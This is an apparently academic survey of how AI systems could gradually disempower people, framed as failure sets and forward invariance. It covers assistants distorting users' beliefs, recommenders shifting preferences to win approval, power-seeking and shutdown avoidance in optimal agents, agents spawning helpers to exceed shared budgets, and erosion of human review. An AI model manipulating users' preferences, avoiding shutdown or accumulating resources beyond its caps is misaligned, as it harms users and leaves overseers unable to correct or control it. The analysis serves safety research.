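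A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. Another Claude model rated this potential in each relevant conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

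The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user sending a message written by the AI and later regretting it. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. The ratings are also fairly coarse. More than 95% fell within one level of a human rater's judgement on a four-level scale, but a difference of one level could still mean confusing moderate with severe.

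Each rating describes a single transcript. Some transcripts contain more than a hundred exchanges, and distorted beliefs often escalated within them. The study therefore captures short trajectories, but it can't show whether the same person became more dependent from month to month. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues caution that the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed. They also found that users gave the moderate and severe cases more approval than average, which is a concern for any developer who trains a model on approval.

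### Acceptable answers and harmful trajectories

Li and colleagues argue that the usual ways of checking AI systems would overlook harm that builds up over a history of use, because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They call the resulting underestimation of such harm *trajectory neglect*.

In one example, a person repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted. In each reply, the assistant acknowledges her distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, it learns which explanations she accepts and offers more of them. A reviewer who reads any one reply finds nothing wrong with it.

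The logical part of this argument is sound. Like the short-sighted filter in the pollutant example, a check on single answers can approve every step of a sequence that ends in F if no variable records how earlier answers affected the user.

A position paper by Li and colleagues includes no new experiments, so it does not establish whether this happens to many people. Li and colleagues draw on social media research, which found that feedback shapes what people post next and that what people see affects their later choices. They treat these findings as a guide to what researchers should measure, not as proof that chatbots have the same effects.

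They also say that repetition doesn't prove harm. Repeated conversations can strengthen learning or make someone less lonely, and advice is often supposed to change what people do. An evaluator therefore has to name an adverse outcome in advance and show that the system contributed to it. Limiting the length of conversations would stop patient tutoring as well as flattery.

Monitoring also intrudes on users' privacy, because the operator must collect intimate information about each user over months to keep b or a measure of dependence up to date. Li and colleagues warn that trajectory safety must not be used to justify unlimited surveillance. A designer could collect less information and accept a wider margin of error, but the filter would then intervene earlier and more often.

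### The moving judge

Calling an outcome adverse requires a standard, and the system may change that standard as well as the outcome. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem with a model in which the AI's actions affect both the world and the person who evaluates it. In the model, θ is the person's *cognitive state*, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations.

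In terms of failure sets, each θ has its own margin c_θ(x), which is negative when the world x is unacceptable to a person in that state. If present preferences decide, the failure set is

F = { (x, θ) : c_θ(x) < 0 }

Suppose the residents want the newspaper to report on 30 council meetings a year and it reports on 20. The town is in F, and it can leave if the newspaper reports on ten more meetings or if the assistant persuades the residents that 12 are enough. A filter that enforces this F accepts either, and the second may be much easier.

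The designer can prevent this by fixing θ, either at the preferences people had before the system arrived or at some ideal. Either choice also gives an ordinary failure set. Adding preferences to the state therefore lets the designer express the harm, but it doesn't determine whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about reward functions, the scores that AI systems learn to maximise.

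They illustrate the difference with Bob, to whom an AI can show conspiracy theories. If it does, Bob becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it leaves him alone, he returns to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob gives 10 points to a step in which the AI leaves him alone and −100 to one in which it shows him conspiracy theories. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives −100 and 100. If he starts as his ordinary self, the totals over ten steps are:

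| Whose preferences decide | Conspiracy theories at every step | None |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob's at each moment | 800 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

Judging the AI by his *later preferences* therefore rewards it for converting him, because it can shape the preferences used to judge it. Later preferences still have some appeal, because people often understand their lives better in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in how language models are commonly trained on human ratings. People rate an answer after reading it, so the model can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

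A person's own satisfaction with the change is also weak evidence because she may be unable to see what she has stopped caring about. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective AI Safety* that long emotional interaction with an AI can alter what a person notices as well as what she wants. Their argument is conceptual, without new data, but it identifies a kind of change that no one could detect from her later preferences, even in principle.

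*Earlier preferences* are useful in a safety proof because the system can't change what someone wanted before it arrived. F therefore stays the same from one step to the next, as recursive feasibility requires. But people have good reasons to change. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his preferences, then under this standard the AI should keep him one. Updating the standard every year might not help, since a person whom the system has kept from changing will express the same preferences again.

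Acting on a person's earlier preferences can also require influence that the person comes to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI encourages him, and he becomes a poet but dislikes the life. Judged by his initial preferences, the AI should keep encouraging him indefinitely.

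*Idealised preferences* are meant to avoid both problems. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and the philosopher Roderick Firth imagined an ideal observer who knows everything. No one can interview such a person, so the designer has to decide what the idealised resident would say about flood defences and schools, which is the decision in dispute.

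The mathematics doesn't determine the right choice either. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her couch. When tired, she dislikes the nudges, but when energised, she is glad of them and wants them even for times when she is tired. Her scores and transitions are identical to Bob's. Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana, but any rule based only on scores and transitions must treat them alike. To separate the two cases, someone must add information about which changes are legitimate.

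One way to avoid choosing which of a person's possible preferences to use in evaluating a policy is to require that it be acceptable under all of them. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This repeats the baseline comparison used for comparative harm for each set of preferences. In Bob's and Diana's cases, only doing nothing meets the requirement. That may be acceptable for an entertainment app, but doing nothing is not safe for the news assistant if residents abandon the paper in the meantime.

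The most defensible compromise for a guarantee is probably to use people's earlier preferences for a limited period and let them revise those preferences in conditions the system doesn't control. For example, a resident might review her settings once a year, after a month without the assistant. This would make it harder for the system to shape the preferences used to evaluate it, though a month may be too short to undo its influence, and the review wouldn't settle whether her earlier or later preferences are right.

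### Constraining recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that people see, raise the same problem in a simpler form. Designers often train them by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time. Each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, so, according to Carroll and colleagues, this training in effect scores recommendations by the user's preferences at the time.

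Under that standard, a longer planning horizon makes manipulation worthwhile. Converting Bob gives a total of 0 after two steps, against 20 for leaving him alone, but after three steps it gives 100 against 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple setting with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way switch between them. If the new preferences yield a higher long-run average score, every optimal policy with a long enough horizon causes the switch.

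A shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create another. Clickbait attracts attention immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Constraining the preferences themselves is a more direct remedy. The strictest constraint in the paper allows only policies under which a person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. It assumes the designer knows those preferences, how they change, and what "without the system" means. The last assumption is hard to meet for a feed, which must show something in some order. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that satisfies the constraint is to do nothing.

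*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll and three others, describes a softer approach. They trained a model on users' past choices, used it to predict how a new recommender would shift preferences, and penalised shifts outside a range considered safe, such as the changes expected without the recommender. The method infers preferences from behaviour and assumes a known formula linking what people want to what they choose. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulative shifts and still kept users engaged, but this doesn't show that the method would correctly predict how real people's preferences shift.

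Sarah Dean and Jamie Morgenstern came closest to invariance in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022). They assume that people's preferences move towards content they enjoy and away from content they dislike. They show that, under this assumption, a recommender with a suitable range of content can keep preferences approximately constant.

Both methods measure harm by how far preferences move, so they limit beneficial changes as well as harmful ones. A recommender that keeps preferences fixed can't turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it also can't help him if he already is one, and it would never introduce a jazz fan to opera.

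## Accumulation of resources by one system or many

Resource accumulation is the easiest of the three cases to write as a failure set, because money, computing power, passwords and permissions are countable, while a resident's capacity to consider alternatives has no agreed scale. It is also a practical concern. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes how, in late 2025, two AI agents in a research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody had given the system a budget or noticed the loop, which ran for eleven days and cost $47,000.

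### A cap as an invariant

Let r be the amount of a resource that a system holds, and let B be the cap. The failure set is

F = { r : r > B }

If an action u can add at most g(u), the filter allows it only when

r + g(u) ≤ B

A system that starts within the cap then stays within it. The fallback policy is to acquire nothing, which leaves r unchanged, so every state within the cap is safe. With a cap of B = 60 and current holdings of r = 55, the filter allows any action that adds at most 5 units, and it only needs to check one step ahead. If there are several resources, the filter repeats the check for each one.

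This fallback is not enough when holdings can grow by themselves. A system that holds £58,000 in shares under a £60,000 cap will exceed the cap if the shares rise by 5%, even if it does nothing. It has to leave room for the largest rise that could occur before it can sell.

The filter also has to know g(u) in advance. Language model providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and Ye and Tan point out that the number of tokens a call uses is known only when the call ends. In one of their trials, the monitor stopped an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens after it had used 56,000. Limiting the length of each answer would give the filter a rough upper bound to check before each call.

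Even a careful check can fail if the records are out of date. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a user who authorises two payments. A coordinator assigns one to agent A and one to agent B, and B pays. A sends its payment too, but the confirmation gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and passes its allowance to B. B pays again, A's payment also goes through, and the user has made three payments instead of two.

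A's payment was a pending effect, like those in the pollutant example, and the coordinator wrongly removed it from the total. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved until there is proof that the payment has gone through or never can. If no proof arrives, that part of the budget stays unused forever, which is wasteful but doesn't break the cap.

### Holdings that a count misses

A system can use resources that belong to someone else. Suppose a firm with £500,000 in the bank pays for whatever an assistant recommends. The assistant's own account is empty, so it is well within any cap on what it holds. To include the firm's money, the designer would have to add a variable for how far the assistant controls the firm's spending, which no ledger records. A director who accepts 95% of the recommendations may be checking each one carefully or not reading them at all. This control is a form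 of influence and is just as hard to measure.

Power can also depend on what others hold. A system with 30 units of computing power has 23% of the total if everyone else has 100 units between them. If the others' holdings fall to 80, its share rises to 27% even if it acquires nothing. If F contains all shares above 25%, a system at the limit has to give up a third of a unit for every unit the others lose to stay out of F. Whether it can do so in time depends on how fast the others' holdings can shrink, so even this simple cap needs a behaviour bound.

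Other resources are harmless until someone combines them. Many firms let one employee enter a payment and require another to approve it, because anyone with both permissions could empty the account. A cap of five permissions would allow this pair but forbid six harmless ones. The designer can instead put dangerous combinations in F, and the filter blocks any permission that would complete one. But someone has to identify those combinations, and 20 permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The check must also cover the combined permissions of systems that work together, since two systems could each hold one permission from a dangerous pair.

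### Power as the ability to reach many goals

In all three cases, the count differs from what the system can do with its holdings. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power directly as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent each goal by a reward function R, which gives every state a score. Their measure is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

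Here V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent does not control its starting state, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In a state that the agent can never leave, its average reward is 1/2. If it can either stay or move permanently to one other state, it gets the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With a choice of nine states, the average is 9/10. Two systems with £1,000 each can therefore differ greatly in POWER if one can spend the money on anything and the other only on stamps.

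Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. This is because swapping rewards between states turns any reward function that favours the branch with fewer options into one that favours the branch with more. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, so agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid it. The result concerns optimal behaviour in finite, fully observed models, and designers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but acknowledge that there is no formal account yet of when seeking POWER disempowers others.

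Since POWER depends only on the state, a designer could cap it by putting all states above some value in F. This cap would be hard to use because computing POWER requires the best policy for a range of goals, and the result depends on which goals the designer includes. The scale also barely distinguishes between powerful systems, since going from 9 options to 99 raises POWER only from 0.90 to 0.99. And a useful assistant needs options. It might be better to set a minimum for the options people have. Turner and colleagues cite experiments with a related measure, in which agents that maximised a person's options were helpful and agents that minimised them were adversarial.

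### A limit shared by a hundred agents

Suppose that 100 agents rent computing power in a region whose electricity grid fails if they hold more than 60 units in total. Each agent has a filter that perfectly enforces a personal limit of 1 unit. If every agent holds 0.9 units, the total is 90 and the grid fails, even though every filter is working correctly. No individual check can detect the problem because each agent's state doesn't include the total.

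Letting every agent look up the total before it acts is only a partial solution. If the total is 59.5 and two agents look at the same moment, each may add 0.4, which brings it to 60.3. Zhu and Wang show that two agents that have lost contact with each other can't both be free to use the last unit of a shared budget. To keep working while out of contact, they need shares of it assigned beforehand.

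The simplest division gives each agent 0.6 units. If every agent stays within its share, the total can't exceed 60, and each agent can enforce its own limit without knowing what the others are doing. However, this wastes budget when some agents are inactive. If only 30 are active, they can use only 18 units, and the other 42 go unused. Ye and Tan recommend keeping a reserve, typically 10 to 15%, and returning unused budget to a common pool. A 10% reserve would reduce each share to 0.54. Agents can also transfer unused shares, as long as the giver's share falls before the recipient's rises.

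Dividing the budget among agents fails when they can create more agents. If each of the 100 agents starts a helper with the same share of 0.6, the total can reach 120, double the budget. Dividing the budget again would give 200 agents 0.3 each, but the original agents may already hold 0.6, which would put them over the new limit. The designer could instead set the share for the largest possible number of agents, which gives 0.06 each for 1,000 agents. If there is no largest number, no fixed share above zero is safe.

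A better rule is that every agent must fund its helpers from its own share. An agent with 0.6 units might keep 0.2 and give 0.2 to each of two helpers. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this keeps total use within the original budget, however many levels of helpers there are. The proof works upwards from the agents that have no helpers:

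1. An agent without helpers uses at most its own budget.
2. An agent with helpers may use only what remains after it has funded them. If each helper's branch stays within its budget, the agent and all its helpers together stay within the agent's budget.
3. Repeating the second step up to the top shows that total use is at most the original budget.

The rule covers only agents whose budgets come from that original budget. If another company brings in 100 agents with a separate budget of 60, both companies can follow the rule while the total reaches 120. Zhu and Wang therefore assume that each original budget is issued only once and that agents can reach the resource only through a gateway that checks every request. An agent with its own credit card is outside the guarantee. Someone must also be able to refuse newcomers, which is easy in a data centre but may not be possible across a whole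 region.

### What each contributor may be forbidden

An agent that holds 0.7 units doesn't cause a blackout by itself, but it can contribute to one. In *Rights against Polluters*, Kernohan discusses what the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg calls an *accumulative harm*, which many people's actions cause together although no single person's action is enough. For example, the exhaust of many cars can make the air unhealthy even though one car's exhaust harms nobody. Kernohan argues that appeals to individual rights can't justify protection from such harms when they affect the public at large, and that regulation should protect people's interests instead. This reasoning suits a shared cap, because residents' clear interest in keeping the grid running can justify forbidding an agent the extra 0.1 even if no particular agent has violated anyone's rights.

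It is hard to say what an agent should do when its own contribution makes no difference. In Derek Parfit's best-known example, the Harmless Torturers, a thousand people each press a button that gives each of a thousand victims an imperceptible electric shock, and together the shocks cause agony. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, explains that Parfit offered two reasons why each torturer acts wrongly. One is that pain can increase imperceptibly, so each torturer adds a little to a thousand people's pain and imposes a great deal of suffering in total. The other is that each belongs to a group whose acts together cause great harm.

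The second reason has drawn more objections. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, points out that a torturer can reply that his act makes no difference and so isn't one of the acts that cause the harm. Parfit tried to specify who belongs to the group, but later admitted that his principles excluded the acts he wanted to include. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit assumed there is an easy way to assign responsibility for single acts when only the effects of the whole set are known.

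*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) argues that in many such cases an act has a small chance of making a large difference. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever 25 have been sold. A customer who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so the expected effect is one more chicken ordered. The grid also has a threshold, and an agent that doesn't know the total risks crossing it with its next purchase. But if the agent knows that the total is only 30, the risk is zero and the argument gives no reason to stop at 0.6. Kagan's argument therefore supports a check against the current total, and fixed shares mainly when agents can't know the total.

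Kagan accepts that this argument doesn't work without a threshold, for example when each factory adds an invisible speck to a haze that gradually darkens the sky. McMahan's account may help here. He imagines people who give the same tiny shocks to separate groups of victims, so that a million victims each feel one faint shock. Each person giving the shocks causes as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer, but McMahan thinks they act less wrongly because they don't add to anyone's agony. On this view, the reason against adding to a harm is stronger when the harm is larger, whether or not the contributors work together. But McMahan's torturers know what they are adding to, so the argument applies most clearly to a designer or an agent that can see the total.

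A regulator can enforce the 0.6 limit without claiming that an agent with 0.7 would have caused a blackout. The limit is justified because it lets everyone be sure of the total without watching everyone else. However, the proof doesn't require equal shares. Giving 60 agents 1 unit each and the other 40 nothing would keep the grid equally safe, so fairness has to be settled separately.

### Safety as control of irreversibility

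Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose limits on a few kinds of power instead of a check on every resource. Part of their case is that small risks of irreversible loss add up over many actions, as the risk from bad months did in the reliance example. They measure the power of a person, institution or AI system by its *control mass*:

control mass = decisions per period × average impact × reach × φ

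Control mass is the number of decisions made per month multiplied by their impact, their reach and φ. Reach is the number of places where each decision takes effect, and φ is the share of decisions that take effect without any real possibility of outside reversal. Whoever has the largest control mass is effectively in charge. For example, a board that makes 10 final decisions a month (φ = 1), each with an impact of 1,000 and a reach of 1, has a control mass of 10,000. An AI system that makes 10,000 decisions a month, each with an impact of 1 and a reach of 5, has a control mass of 5,000 if φ = 0.1. If the firm raises φ to 0.3, the system's control mass rises to 15,000 and exceeds the board's, although the impact of each decision is unchanged.

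Shu and Wei argue that control tends to concentrate. Organisations send more work to whichever decision-maker performs best for its cost, and other processes adapt to it, which makes it still more attractive. In their equation, the leader's share approaches 100%, but this result depends on the assumption that the advantage from past use never fades. Suppose two systems compete under the paper's routing rule, one has a permanent lead of 0.2 in utility, and past use adds at most 0.1 per period. The leader ends up with about 99% of the work if the advantage from past use fades by 2% per period, but only about 60% if it fades by 10%. Concentration is plausible, but its extent has to be determined empirically, and Shu and Wei acknowledge that their model still needs calibration.

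They propose three boundaries:

- AI systems have no authority to make irreversible decisions.
- AI systems have no direct control over critical resources, such as computing clusters, weapons or capital accounts.
- AI systems can't expand their own authority and capacity faster than a fixed rate ε without outside approval.

Shu and Wei's main theorem states that if these boundaries hold at all times, every AI system's control mass stays below that of the most powerful human institution. This assumes invariance instead of proving it. To prove it, they would have to show that someone always has an action available that keeps the boundaries in place. The next part of the paper instead describes how organisations weaken such boundaries step by step to save time and money.

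The theorem also has problems even if the boundaries hold. The third boundary limits the rate of expansion but not its total, so with ε = 0.1 a year, a system's authority can grow by 5 in fifty years. Its operators can also give it more work. If the AI system in the example makes 30,000 decisions a month instead of 10,000, with φ still at 0.1, its control mass is 15,000 and it overtakes the board without crossing any boundary. The proof avoids this by considering only irreversible decisions, critical resources and self-expansion, but this reduces the theorem to little more than the claim that humans have more authority in areas where AI systems have almost none.

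The boundaries also do not cover the two problems described earlier. The firm that pays for whatever its assistant recommends complies with the second boundary, because the assistant does not directly control the account. The theorem compares each AI system with the human institution separately, so a hundred AI systems with a control mass of 1 each would all be below an institution with 60, though together they would have 100.

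The boundaries are still useful, and engineers could enforce the first two with the same kind of gateway that protects a budget. It is harder to stop the organisation from changing the gateway's rules. The first boundary gives AI no authority over irreversible decisions, so even one such decision violates it. A reviewer who discovers a relaxed rule a month later can restore it, but by then the system may have made a decision that nobody can undo. The boundary is invariant only if the reviewer can block a change before it takes effect, and keeps that power for as long as the guarantee is supposed to last.

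## Erosion of institutions

A reviewer needs time, training and authority to block changes to an AI system's rules. An institution can lose all three without anyone deciding to abolish review. Suppose a town council introduces a score that estimates how likely each housing benefit claim is to be fraudulent. Officers still make every decision, claimants can still appeal, and the score is only advisory under a written policy.

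### How review decays

Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, describes how an office like this can change over months of routine use. In the council's case, the process would have four steps:

1. *Deference.* Officers work to deadlines. Agreeing with the score is quick, and it becomes the safe choice once supervisors treat the score as standard practice. Overrides become rare, although nobody has forbidden them.
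2. *New rules.* The council writes the habit into its procedures. Forms ask for the score first, high scores go straight to investigation, and managers track how consistent officers are with one another.
3. *Fewer reviewers.* The score seems reliable and few people appeal, so the council moves appeals staff to the claims desk.
4. *Self-made data.* The developer retrains the model on the council's records, which now depend on whom earlier scores sent for investigation.

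Training a model on an office's past investigations can mislead even a careful developer. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims from each of two neighbourhoods, and 5% are fraudulent in both. If it investigates 80% of the claims from the first and 20% from the second, it finds 40 frauds in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate the first neighbourhood as four times as risky. Testing the model on held-out records would not expose the mistake, because the same pattern of investigation produced them.

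*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes the same loop in language models, whose outputs end up in the training data of later models, so errors can compound. Deference can also reinforce itself. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that a system that can only talk gains power at the rate its user stops second-guessing it, and that its own outputs drive this rate. A trial in the council's first month, when officers still check everything, would therefore understate the system's later influence.

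Basir cites earlier studies of public agencies but gives no override rates or staffing figures, so the account shows how review could decay but not how often it does.

### Drift in safety engineering

Safety researchers described this pattern long before agencies used AI. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving within three boundaries. These mark where the organisation goes bankrupt, where staff have more work than they can bear, and where accidents happen. As managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff try to avoid overwork, both tend to move the work towards the accident boundary.

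Rasmussen added that layers of protection hide the movement. If a plant has several independent safeguards, dropping one usually has no visible effect, and the people who dropped it conclude that they didn't need it. The danger of their decision depends on which safeguards others have dropped elsewhere.

The American engineer Nancy Leveson developed this into a theory of safety as control in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In her account, each level of a hierarchy, from the legislature down to the operator, places constraints on the level below and needs feedback on whether they still hold. Accidents happen when constraints are missing or people stop enforcing them.

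One of her cases is the water supply of Walkerton, Ontario. In the 1990s, the provincial government cut the environment ministry's budget and left water testing to private laboratories, without requiring them to report bad results to the authorities. In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a well. The laboratory informed only the town's water utility, whose manager concealed the result. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. A modeller who defined the failure set by contaminated water would have had no warning when the government made the cuts. To get one, the modeller would have had to include inspections and reporting duties in the state, like the pending effects in the pollutant example.

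Rasmussen and Leveson explain which way organisations tend to move and where to look for missing controls. But they give no equations for how fast a ministry loses its capacity, so their accounts alone aren't enough to compute M, the maximal safe set.

### From one office to a whole society

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to economies, cultures and states. These systems serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need people to run them. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI takes over most of their work, the government loses that reason to serve them, and voting may not be enough to make up for the loss. This can happen without any AI system seizing power or making a sudden leap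 in ability.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how effects on individuals could contribute to the erosion of institutions. They expect people to face competition from humans working with AI assistants before they face it from autonomous AI. If these human-AI teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important work will move away from those values even though people still take part in it.

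*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the decline as a causal chain. Institutions come to see human deliberation as a bottleneck, so they delegate more. People who no longer make decisions lose the ability to make them and then to contest them, and the delegation becomes irreversible. Each step is plausible, but the outcome requires all of them. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the full chain would occur in only 41% of cases.

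*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a process in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In its example scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have already worn down trust and institutions when a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Governments can no longer coordinate a response.

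A loss of resilience is easy to miss even in a single office. Suppose each of the council's reviewers can handle 100 appeals a month, and the office receives 200. Two reviewers can keep up as well as five, so a cut from five to two has no visible effect. Then a faulty update to the score raises the number of appeals to 500 a month. Five reviewers could have handled them all, but with two the backlog grows by 300 a month.

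### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as though society would not resist. Technology has provoked organised resistance before. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 striking American screenwriters demanded rules on AI. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions are so different. That variation would make a global and permanent loss of influence less likely.

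This is a reasonable criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, but resistance does not always slow the process down. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and Kasirzadeh does mention resistance, in a loop where citizens oppose surveillance and governments respond with more of it. Whether resistance restores an institution or speeds up its decline probably depends on how much power people still have when they begin to resist.

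*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It points out that humans can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an AI which reliably shares people's goals might decide better. If such a system handled the council's appeals, claimants could be better off with no human reviewers. A failure set defined by the number of human reviewers would then flag an improvement as a failure, just as a limit on changes in belief flags good teaching. However, the council would still need a way to find out whether the system shared people's goals, which is one purpose of having human reviewers.

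The post also raises the possibility that societies could deal with such problems as they emerge, whereas people might notice an AI takeover too late. Kolt and colleagues are less confident about waiting. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best early, when the least is known, and may achieve little by the time the evidence is complete.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as too late. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. The council's backlog isn't permanent in this sense. If training new reviewers takes a year, about 3,600 appeals will have piled up before they start, which is bad for the claimants but recoverable. Recovery would be much harder if everyone who could train a reviewer had left.

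### Basir's proposal

In a 2026 paper, Basir tries to make erosion something an engineer can rule out. The paper expresses an earlier framework, *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025), as a *Petri net*, a kind of diagram that computer scientists use for processes that run side by side. The framework translates values into explicit constraints, enforces them with safeguards, monitors them, and leaves high-impact decisions to a governing body.

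A Petri net has *places*, which hold tokens, and *transitions*, which move them. Arrows run from places to transitions and from transitions to places. A transition can fire when each of its input places holds enough tokens. Firing removes those tokens and adds new ones to the output places. The state of the net is the number of tokens in each place, called a *marking*.

Basir then declares some markings forbidden. A function φ translates each marking m into a condition of the real institution, and m is forbidden if φ(m) lies outside the acceptable region, or in other words inside the failure set F. The system is responsible if and only if

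φ(m) ∉ F for every marking m that the net can reach from its starting marking

This is forward invariance stated for a net. Each layer of the earlier framework gets a counterpart:

| Layer | Counterpart in the net |
|---|---|
| Values | Forbidden markings |
| Impact modelling | Paths and loops that lead towards them |
| Safeguards | Permits, rate limits and other conditions on firing |
| Feedback to users | Parts of the net that shape how people respond to the system |
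| Auditing | Counters and alarms that show how near a forbidden marking is |
| Governance | Authorised changes to the net itself |

Basir's main institutional example is a public agency that scores people for risk, in areas such as welfare, parole or immigration. The net has six places and six transitions:

| Number | Place | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officers' time, training and authority to override | The system presents a score |
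| 2 | Scores present in the workflow | An officer defers to the score |
| 3 | The institution's reliance on scores | The agency writes the score into its procedures |
| 4 | Oversight and review capacity | The agency cuts oversight because the score seems reliable |
| 5 | Changes in how the population behaves | People adapt to being scored |
| 6 | Data shaped by earlier scores | The developer retrains the model |

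Basir calls each transition defensible on its own, but together they can form a dangerous loop. Deferring to the model increases reliance on it, reliance leads to cuts in oversight, and the developer retrains the model with less scrutiny. Basir forbids markings (system states) in which human discretion has effectively disappeared, reliance exceeds review capacity, or self-generated data overwhelm the auditors.

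The risk-scoring case describes these limits only in words. A parallel case about traffic control gives a template in which a marking is forbidden if queues and reliance are at or above certain thresholds and the capacity to prioritize emergency vehicles is at or below another. Basir assigns no numbers to the thresholds and no starting marking to either net, so nobody can calculate whether a forbidden marking is reachable.

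The loop also contains a mistake. An arrow runs from the transition that cuts oversight to place 4, which holds oversight. In a Petri net such an arrow adds tokens, so as drawn, every cut would increase the agency's capacity for review. The loop makes sense if place 4 counts lost oversight instead.

### Five reviewers and three permits

A smaller net shows what the method can do. Let one place hold deferrals, another hold review capacity C, and a third hold permits K. The council starts with no deferrals, a capacity of 5 and 3 permits, and the marking is forbidden if capacity is 1 or below. There are two transitions:

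- *Defer* adds one deferral and can fire at any time.
- *Cut* removes three deferrals, one unit of capacity and one permit.

Without the permits, twelve deferrals would justify four cuts and bring capacity down to 1. With them, the worst that can happen is this:

| Stage | Deferrals | Capacity | Permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| After three deferrals and a cut | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After three more and a cut | 0 | 3 | 1 |
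| After three more and a cut | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| After three more deferrals | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A fourth cut can't occur because no permits remain. A deferral changes neither capacity (C) nor the number of permits (K), and a cut lowers both by one, so C − K always equals 2. Since K can't be negative, C is never below 2.

The result doesn't depend on how fast officers come to trust the score, which is useful because nobody can predict the rate of deference at launch. Capacity stays at 2 or more even after a million deferrals. But because the result is independent of that rate, the net can't be used to predict whether the cuts will take two months or twenty years.

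Suppose a third transition lets officials issue new permits. C − K is then no longer constant, and failure is reachable again because one extra permit is enough for the fourth cut. Officials could keep the guarantee by issuing a permit only when they hire a reviewer, which raises C and K together, but the proof would then rely on their following that rule. The next section discusses who may change the rules.

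Reviewers can also resign without a permit. If the net includes resignations, four resignations are enough to reach failure. Adding a transition for hiring doesn't help under Basir's definition, because every sequence of events that was possible before remains possible. Likewise, if Jedlička's protesters can restore reviewers, the net gains possible futures but keeps the bad ones.

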